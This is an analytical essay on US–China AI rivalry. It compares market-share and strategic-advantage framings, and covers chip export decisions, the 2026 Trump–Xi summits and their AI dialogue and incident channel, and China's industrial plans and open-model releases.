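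In September 2025, Sriram Krishnan said that "the metric is market share." He suggested counting tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, though Axios noted that this would be hard to measure, especially for Chinese systems. The choice of measure matters because a country can gain share in one layer of the AI stack while losing it in another. If a Brazilian company runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, the United States gains by Sacks's measure but loses if officials count the tokens that each country's models process.

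At the same event, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the related objection that selling even older chips to China was self-defeating, because they would help Chinese companies improve their models and take customers from American ones. Axios pointed out another inconsistency. The administration was requiring Nvidia to hand over part of its revenue from sales to China, money the company could otherwise have used to grow.

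### Why officials thought there was time

The market-share framing made sense to these officials largely because they did not expect a sudden breakthrough. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he was encouraged that five American companies were competing at the frontier and that none had gained all the power. He expected open models to offer 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, which would suit many customers. He also thought the profits would go to many specialised products instead of one superintelligence. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their work.

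Krishnan was blunter. In a post that month he called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong".

If they were right, Washington had little reason to withhold chips, and revenue from a large customer base would pay for the next generation of chips and models.

But Sacks's evidence was mostly about competition between American companies. Five American companies could have similar models and all be far ahead of China. He had shown that a single company was unlikely to control AI, but not whether a single country might. The only part of his post directly about China was his observation that the country had gone "all-in" on open models, where he wanted more American companies to compete.

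One half of his argument has held up better in 2026 than the other. Models are still close in capability, now between the two countries as well as within the United States. But the claim that AGI is not imminent looks much weaker than it did. AI agents now carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, and AI needs much less prompting than it did a year ago, which counts against the expectation that it would remain a tool in need of constant prompting.

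A close race also doesn't rule out a sudden breakthrough, because even a lead of a few months could become overwhelming if progress kept accelerating. Officials can no longer justify the market-share framing on the grounds that AI is improving slowly, but they can still reasonably defend it on the grounds that knowledge spreads quickly.

### The strategic language that remained

Other members of the administration had continued to talk about power. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned foreign governments against cheap technology that authoritarian states subsidise and export. He said that accepting it would let an authoritarian master into a country's information systems. In an interview that May, he worried that if the United States paused AI development and China did not, people might be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

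Vance's Paris warning shows how easily talk of market share turns into talk of strategic advantage. He was discussing customers' choice of supplier, but treated the supplier's market share as a form of control over them. If market share gives Chinese AI suppliers that control in Europe, Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to a world in which 80 per cent of computing power is American.

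In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department would use federal data and supercomputers to build an AI platform for scientific research. In his order he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, the US–China commission had asked for a Manhattan Project-style race to AGI. Genesis is a programme for speeding up science, so Trump's comparison was probably more alarming than the policy.

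In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues face the same choice between speed and safety, and Hegseth was recommending less safety. But he described a continuing race and did not predict a decisive breakthrough, so his argument threatens arms-race stability more than it gives anyone a reason to strike first.

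Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios wrote a memo alleging "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A company might make the same complaint about a competitor that copied its products, but it becomes a dispute between governments when a White House adviser makes it about another country.

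Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 23 June that the "biggest risk" from AI was that China would get ahead. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that two Republicans in Congress went further two days later, at an event on export controls. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero of the AI contest and China the supervillain. Senator Jim Banks said that the race was "a moral race" as well as an economic and military one. Governments can negotiate over market shares, as Washington and Tokyo did over computer chips, but a moral race may be the hardest kind to settle because it has no shares to negotiate.

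Some of the pressure came from industry. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper on AI leadership in 2028, less than two years away. The company had long supported export controls, and, consistent with this, Amodei objected to selling even older chips. Anthropic therefore disagreed with the White House about both how much time was left and what to sell. In June, Anthropic also proposed letting the government block the release of frontier models that failed independent safety tests. It evidently favoured holding China back while accepting stricter rules for itself, whereas Hegseth treated competition as a reason to accept more risk.

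### The reaction to Kimi K3

The release of a strong Chinese model in July 2026 tested how a supporter of the market-share framing would respond to a Chinese advance. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models, at roughly 40 per cent lower cost. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights on 27 July.

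Sacks called this "concerning" the next day, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He had given up the title of AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. He blamed bans on new data centres and a push to have federal agencies approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He still wanted to address risks "in a targeted way", but rejected what he called bureaucratic controls fuelled by hysteria.

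Cheaper competitors are normal in an ordinary market, and one good result in a coding test does not decide anything. Sacks had predicted that cheap open models would attract many customers, yet he treated K3 as a step towards national defeat. He proposed fewer checks on American models, much as he had after DeepSeek released R1. He did not propose sabotaging Moonshot or starting a secret military project.

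The adviser's post fits the formal models, which suggest that commercial rivals have plenty of reason to hurry but little reason to attack each other. However, one adviser's post cannot show how a whole government would react.

K3 also showed a weakness in purely American rules, since Washington cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Sacks saw this as a reason not to slow American companies down, but it is at least as good a reason to seek an understanding with Beijing, which the administration had already begun to do.

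### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. At the talks on 14 May, Xi asked whether the two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The phrase refers to the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

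AI played a small part in the Trump-Xi summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned technology competition. There was talk of "standard guardrails" for AI, but The Next Web reported that the governments had not agreed on the record what these would cover and had produced no schedule, working group or signed text. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

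The summit also created a Board of Trade to negotiate over "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations noted that this seemed to exclude advanced chips and AI, along with Taiwan and export controls. The two governments treated AI as too sensitive for ordinary trade talks, despite what Krishnan had said about the metric. If they had thought of AI as a market, the board would have been a natural place to discuss it.

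### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) describes these talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. At the meetings, Bessent pressed for a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

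After the 23 to 25 September visit, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced the incident channel that Bessent wanted. The governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

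"Super intelligence" is misleading here. Trump wanted the term to replace "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A "super intelligence incident" could therefore involve an ordinary AI system, and the dialogue's name does not show that either government expected AI far more capable than people or was planning for decisive strategic advantage. The new name could also cause misunderstandings. When American officials say they intend to lead in superintelligence, a foreign analyst has to work out whether the officials mean the AI industry or something closer to the world domination Bostrom describes.

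Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, and these gaps could matter in a crisis. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American power company's computers by mistake, a quick call could stop Washington from taking it for an attack by the Chinese state. But Beijing would first have to find out what had happened, perhaps from a company that wanted to hide it, and then decide to admit it. Washington would also have to believe the explanation. An agreed list of reportable incidents would make each of these steps easier.

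Trump was willing to exchange information but not to accept common rules. At the time of the September meeting, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was consistent with what Kratsios had told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In the terms of the formal models, Washington was offering to share some information about the race but refusing to slow down.

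### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent explained most clearly how the two countries might compete while managing the risks they share. In a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The Straits Times reported that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences and accepted that their interests would not always coincide.

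Only five months earlier, the same official had called China getting ahead the biggest risk. He may have changed his mind, but the two views are compatible, since a person can fear both losing a competition and an accident that would hurt both competitors. Jake Sullivan had combined these concerns in much the same way under Biden.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November during an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. He said the agreement would hold despite the competition for supremacy because it had "nothing to do with competition". But he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions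 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The terms of the leaders' agreement are unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

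On either reading, it would go further than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent was speaking on television about a private conversation, and China's published account does not confirm this part of it. Until Beijing confirms it, the narrower 2024 agreement is firmer.

Trump and Xi themselves also contributed much to the friendly tone. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem." *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the remark and also describes new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

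### American and Chinese versions

The two governments described these meetings in similar words, except on the points that matter most for stability.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| September dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits, with a channel for incidents | The same |
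| Basis of the relationship, September | "Respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | The same, with fairness ruling out "unilateral absolute advantage" |
| Technological lead | American laboratories must keep theirs | The two countries should use their strengths and not guard against each other |
| Human control, November | No major military operation without a human being involved | AI must always remain under human control |

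The disagreement over the name is the least important one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the September agreement without using the term "super intelligence", but the two versions otherwise match. They match because the agreement requires so little that both governments can exchange views without stopping anything they are doing.

The difference in wording on human control is more serious. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That principle could cover a company's chatbot as well as a missile, and Xinhua did not mention military decisions. It is broader than Bessent's but commits China's armed forces to nothing specific.

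The phrase "strategic stability" may cause the most trouble. In these texts it describes the whole relationship, a much broader meaning than it has in nuclear strategy. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the September visit that strategic stability's principle of fairness meant rejecting zero-sum competition and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). American officials had accepted the word "fairness" but not that definition. Bessent wanted American laboratories to stay ahead, and Sacks's 80 per cent target would be close to an absolute advantage in computing power.

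Washington could therefore think it had agreed to manage a competition it still intended to win, while Beijing could claim that Washington had agreed to stop trying to win by a large margin. Beijing would then see each new restriction on chips as a broken promise, while Washington would see it as normal policy. The governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could settle this if they are willing to write down what the phrase forbids.

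### What the order of events implies

The timing of the US–China talks on AI is evidence against the idea that only commercial language can calm the rivalry. The two countries held no dialogue on AI in the year of "the metric is market share". Their talks began in May 2026 and expanded in September and November, when American officials were talking about superintelligence, cyberattacks and supervillains. The Geneva meeting of 2024 also took place while Washington was seeking the largest possible lead in advanced chips.

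A defender of the market-share framing could reply that the commercial turn of 2025 may have made it easier for American officials to talk to Chinese officials, because they had stopped treating every chip sale as a step towards Chinese dominance. Bessent, the treasury secretary, led much of the effort, and the September talks on AI took place alongside talks on trade. This is possible, but trade may have helped simply because each side wanted something. Trump wanted exports for farmers and a steadier supply of rare earths, and Xi wanted lower tariffs and fewer restrictions. The two governments might have talked about AI however they framed the competition.

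AI models had also become more capable, which made accidents and misuse more worrying. This could explain both the new language and the new talks. If so, the language did not cause the talks, and more speeches about shared danger would not necessarily lead to more talks. The sequence does show that a government can loudly express its fear of losing and still negotiate.

Talks are also a poor measure of stability. The incident channel and better military communications could help crisis stability by making it easier to explain an accident before the other side retaliates, but they do not slow the build-up. Between May and November neither government agreed to train fewer models, build fewer data centres or test its systems for longer, and Trump said he was avoiding new guardrails because they might cause the United States to lose its lead.

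## Chinese official statements and conduct

China's published plans focus far more on putting AI into factories, hospitals and phones than on building AGI. This focus is closer to the market-share framing than the strategic-advantage one, although the plans also include goals of a more advanced army and world leadership in AI. American statements have done little to reassure Beijing. Chinese state media have interpreted both talk of winning the race and talk of slowing it down as attempts to hold China back.

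### Plans for industry

In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which alarmed Washington. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion).

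In its AI plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. It also wanted companies to choose their own technical routes, with the government supplying plans, support and rules. A first-mover advantage is far less than the world domination Bostrom describes, and most of the plan's numerical targets concerned industry. Still, an American could find both the market-share and strategic-advantage framings in the plan, as a reader in Beijing could in the US AI Action Plan of 2025.

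By August 2025 the emphasis had shifted to adoption. In its AI+ Initiative, the State Council (2025) set targets for AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to Transformer, the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The targets are loosely defined, since a phone with an AI assistant might count, but they give local officials specific figures to meet. In July 2026 the Chongqing municipal government's AI development plan for 2026–2030 repeated the 90 per cent target and added a target of building a core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. Officials there will presumably advance their careers by raising adoption and output rather than by achieving a breakthrough in AGI.

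### The Chinese term for AGI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, mentions "exploring pathways" towards general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention general AI. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the wording is deliberately cautious and implies neither an early date nor confidence in any one method. Much of the rest of the plan's material on AI repeats the AI+ Initiative almost word for word.

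The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* is also the ordinary word for the general-purpose models that the plan contrasts with specialised industrial ones, and some Chinese writers apply the whole term to today's large language models. So Beijing may have announced a search for a route to AGI in the American sense, or only that it wants AI that can do many jobs. Translating the term as "AGI" brings in the American idea of a finish line, which may not be in the original.

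The White House created the opposite problem when it adopted "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. Xiao has suggested that the two countries hold a dialogue on terminology. This would take little effort and now looks more useful than it did before.

Commentators also disagree about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds it "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had built seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" and a confidence that Chinese planners lacked five years earlier. But the plan applies those measures to computer chips, machine tools, basic software and other weak points in China's supply chains, and deals with AI research separately. It shows urgency about dependence on foreign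 suppliers, which affects AI too, but not about AGI.

### What Xi means by control

Xi Jinping's fullest public statement on the subject is his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called for AI to be "always under human control" and for better measures against "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically.

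"Control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, so this statement may not express the shared-risk framing it resembles. Arcesati notes that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Chinese word for safety also means security. Xi could have been thinking of AI that escapes its developers' control, spreads forbidden opinions or depends on American suppliers. Arcesati doubts that his speech shows a concern with alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. The Five-Year Plan gives only "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches" as examples of AI's risks.

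Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest change in how Chinese officials discuss AI safety. When Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the most general models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, they talk about it more, partly because foreign customers and governments expect a leading country to do so. That motive would be commercial, but it could still make officials more willing to discuss the risks.

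The armed forces use similar language. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, which also gave him an opportunity to criticise Washington. According to Janes, the Five-Year Plan that China adopted the same month prioritises "intelligentised" warfare and emphasises unmanned and autonomous systems. The plan is compatible with the spokesman's statement only if "human control" allows considerable autonomy.

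### The case that China wants adoption

Many China specialists think Washington has misread Beijing's aims. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers compete in different areas than American ones. Elsewhere he lists these areas as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. A March 2026 article in the state newspaper China Daily questioned whether people want superintelligence at all and argued that AI should remain a tool.

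Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports the view of an expert from a leading Chinese university. The expert said that some people in China are interested in AGI, but that it does not drive Party policy or most investors' decisions, and that hundreds of smaller companies are competing to sell products that make money now. The source is one unnamed academic at a conference, though the account fits the published plans.

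Spending figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known developers, raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it leaves out what large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own profits. Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led project to build AGI by the American method would need.

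The Five-Year Plan complicates that last point. It provides for a national system to monitor and schedule computing power, and for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters. Scheduling spreads capacity across many users, whereas a crash programme would concentrate it on a few enormous training runs. But a government that already monitored and directed computing power across the country could concentrate it much faster if its policy changed. In April 2025 Xi had told the Politburo that China should develop AI using its system for mobilising resources nationwide, as Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reported.

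### The case that China is racing too

The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said that they are pursuing AGI. Some prominent scientists, among them Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will require AI that can act in the physical world. They disagree with Silicon Valley more about how to reach AGI than about whether to pursue it, and China's large investment in robots could serve both commercial purposes and their research.

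Xi's language can also be grand. In April 2025 he called AI a "strategic technology" but admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and key technologies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026) quotes him making a similar remark to ministers. He usually compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These comparisons sound less threatening than one with nuclear weapons, but they do not rule out dominance, since steam-powered British warships helped to defeat China in the First Opium War.

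China's military AI programmes are the clearest evidence that Beijing wants more than commercial success. The 2017 plan called for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and weapons, and for civilian advances to pass quickly into defence. American analysts therefore have much the same reason to distrust Chinese companies' commercial success as Chinese analysts have to distrust American companies with Pentagon contracts. But pursuing military AI does not imply seeking a decisive strategic advantage. Every large army is buying it, and China's published aims describe a modern force, not a way to escape nuclear retaliation.

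A shortage of chips may explain much of what looks like restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would not be sensible for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Chan cites both constraints on the industry and government policy. Much of the conduct that specialists cite could result from either.

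| Conduct | If Beijing mainly wants adoption | If Chinese labs would race but lack chips |
|---|---|---|
| Spending far below American levels | Useful products do not need more | There are too few chips to buy |
| Effort on efficient models | Cheap models spread faster | Efficient models need fewer chips |
| Open release of models | It wins users abroad | Users supply their own computing power |
| Studies of very large clusters | Capacity for many customers | Preparation for bigger training runs |

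If China prefers adoption to racing, it would use the extra chips mostly to serve customers once chips were plentiful, but if only scarcity has kept it from racing, it would train much larger models. In the second case, American officials cannot assume that China's present conduct would continue after the chip controls ended.

Chinese companies already appear to respond to what American models can do. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos raised fears in Beijing of cyberattacks and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. A powerful model can apparently lead companies to race, whatever either government calls the competition.

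### Giving models away

The open release of Chinese AI models counts against the view that Beijing is racing for dominance, because a state that expected AI to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government could stop these releases and has not, so officials must have found the risks of recent models acceptable.

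Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. They help start-ups attract investors and staff, and they suit companies with too few chips to serve users while also training the next model. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the open-model policy, since the state already monitors the domestic internet closely, but a serious cyber threat to China might. An American and British government assessment had found that the leading Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber abilities, which may be why the threat was not yet serious enough to end the policy.

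Beijing has nevertheless moved towards tighter control of its AI technology. In July 2026 officials discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name), according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to stop misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, a danger the shared-risk framing would also emphasise.

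The proposal covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. It does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology that is already public. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The immediate effect therefore looks more like supervision than closure.

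The exemptions matter for the argument about market share because they cover the kind of access that Beijing could withdraw later. A company that uses a Chinese model through a website loses it if Beijing orders the service to stop, but a company that has downloaded the weights, which the proposal does regulate, keeps them. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is not cutting anyone off but is making clear that it can. The ability to cut off access is the power over a hub that Farrell and Newman described.

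### What outsiders cannot see

Chinese leaders may take AGI more seriously than its near-absence from their plans suggests. Biden's officials were considering AGI in private while they justified chip controls by existing military uses, and Chinese leaders may be equally reticent. Five-year plans are also meant to give officials tasks, and because nobody knows how to build AGI, planners could set little more specific than "explore pathways."

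China's military work on AI is harder still to judge. Public documents describe the military's aims but not its AI budget or how much freedom its autonomous systems have. Its AI spending is also hard to separate from civilian spending because government policy is for the two sectors to share technology. Outsiders also cannot count the chips that Chinese companies obtain by working around American export controls.

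In the late 1950s, American analysts had a similar lack of evidence about Soviet intentions, assumed what Moscow must want, and were badly wrong. It is reasonable to conclude that China has no visible crash programme to build AGI. A programme of that size would be hard to hide, but a smaller project that relied on a clever method might not be.

### How Beijing hears American framings

In July 2025, a participant in Shanghai complained that the first line of the US AI Action Plan had hurt Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. Inside China, an official who wants longer testing is easier to dismiss when the US has just announced a race for global dominance. But the complaint came from a single participant, and the advocates recovered quickly. By the following summer, the Five-Year Plan had several passages on AI safety, the premier's annual report had called for better AI governance for the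 first time, and Xi had spoken of losing control of AI. The advocates might have made more progress without the American line.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, which he said would require cooperation with China. In the same essay, he called for continued restrictions on chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

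Ten days later, the speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, took the opposite position, arguing that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Global Times drew the same conclusion from both positions. In an article that Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reprinted, the industry analyst Ma Jihua said that American officials wanted to preserve their country's technological hegemony, while companies talked of slowing down to keep competitors from catching up. He added that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to do so.

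This does not prove the shared-risk framing fails in Beijing, because Amodei had combined it with a demand for chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Global Times is also often more nationalistic than Chinese diplomacy. Less than two weeks after its editorial, Xi agreed in Washington to a dialogue on AI.

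Chinese reactions to the market-share framing are harder to isolate, because officials usually respond to American measures and accusations rather than to how the competition is described. When American security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models by distillation, the commerce ministry replied that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". In October the ministry also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Xi said in Shanghai, without naming the United States, that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

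Beijing can resent an American bid for customers on purely commercial grounds, as an attempt at monopoly. The goal of having most of the world run on an American AI stack gives it a reason for that resentment. Lee observes that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

China is pursuing market share, though it does not use the phrase. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, and an AI-based weather warning system for 30 countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the popularity of open Chinese models as a rare chance for China to make the world depend on its stack. Washington could see this as a bid for control, much as Beijing sees the American export programme.

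Kulacki thinks it is a mistake to expect economic rivalry of this kind to stay peaceful. He argues that governments wrote the post-1945 trade rules because they believed unrestrained competition between nations endangered peace. Nuclear weapons and alliances probably did more than trade rules to keep that peace. But he identifies a real gap, since the United States and China have agreed on almost no rules for competition in AI. However, Beijing has responded to the supposed American monopoly with cheap models, training places and export rules, none of which gives either country a reason to strike first.

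Calmer American language would probably reassure Beijing only slightly, because a government hostile to China's rise could easily use it too. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks it 70 per cent likely that Washington wants to hold China back. A government with that aim might talk about market share 80 per cent of the time, and a government without it 90 per cent. Hearing such talk should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 67 per cent. Suppose instead that Washington lifts a restriction that a government with that aim would lift 20 per cent of the time, and one without it 80 per cent. The estimate should fall from 70 to about 37 per cent. The restrictions on advanced chips matter most to Beijing. Lifting them would also give China the computing power to race, and its response would show whether a shortage of computing power was all that had held it back.

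## What happened to trade in chips and models

The United States eased its restrictions once, in December 2025, when President Trump cleared the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 was much stronger than any chip American rules had let Nvidia sell there since late 2023. Few H200s reached Chinese data centres, mostly because the Chinese government would not let them in, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

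The two framings lead to opposite policies most clearly on chip exports, where pursuing market share means selling chips to China and pursuing strategic advantage means withholding them. American policy has gone back and forth between the two.

### Bans, reversals and redesigned chips

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington bars sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, and Nvidia sells the H800 instead |
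| October 2023 | Washington bars the H800 too, and Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | Washington blocks the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | Washington allows the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| September 2025 | Beijing tells Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington allows the H200 and takes 25 per cent |
| August 2026 | Beijing lets in a few thousand H200s at a time |
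| November 2026 | Washington restricts Chinese use of American chips in other countries, and Nvidia stops H200 sales |

The 2022 controls set limits on a chip's performance, and Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under them. The H800 could do the same calculations as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which matters when thousands of chips train a model together. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 until the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the limits. Its successor, the H20, is poorly suited to training models but runs trained ones well.

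Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, persuaded Trump to drop the H20 ban by lobbying him personally, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Huang argued that the United States was better off with China depending on American-designed chips than doing without them. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

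The terms for the H200 are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they would refuse it. Nvidia could send China and Macau no more than half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers, and no American order could wait as a result. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips before export. This detour let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. (The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax a chip from Taiwan when it arrives for testing.)

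The rule was a compromise between the two framings. It allowed a large commercial trade while trying to guarantee that American customers had at least twice as many H200s as Chinese customers, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits to China. But it was also a big concession, because an H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as an H20 by the Commerce Department's measure of processing performance.

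### Why Beijing kept the chips out

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the US government wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". His wording recalls the nineteenth-century opium trade. Phenomenal World reports that the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they quickly told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 chips. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

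This is one of the clearest cases of American talk about market share affecting Chinese policy. Lutnick had told Beijing that the sales were meant to make China dependent, which gave it a good reason to refuse them. His remark can't explain everything, because China had been trying to make its own chips since the United States cut off Huawei in 2019, and it remained reluctant to buy long after the interview.

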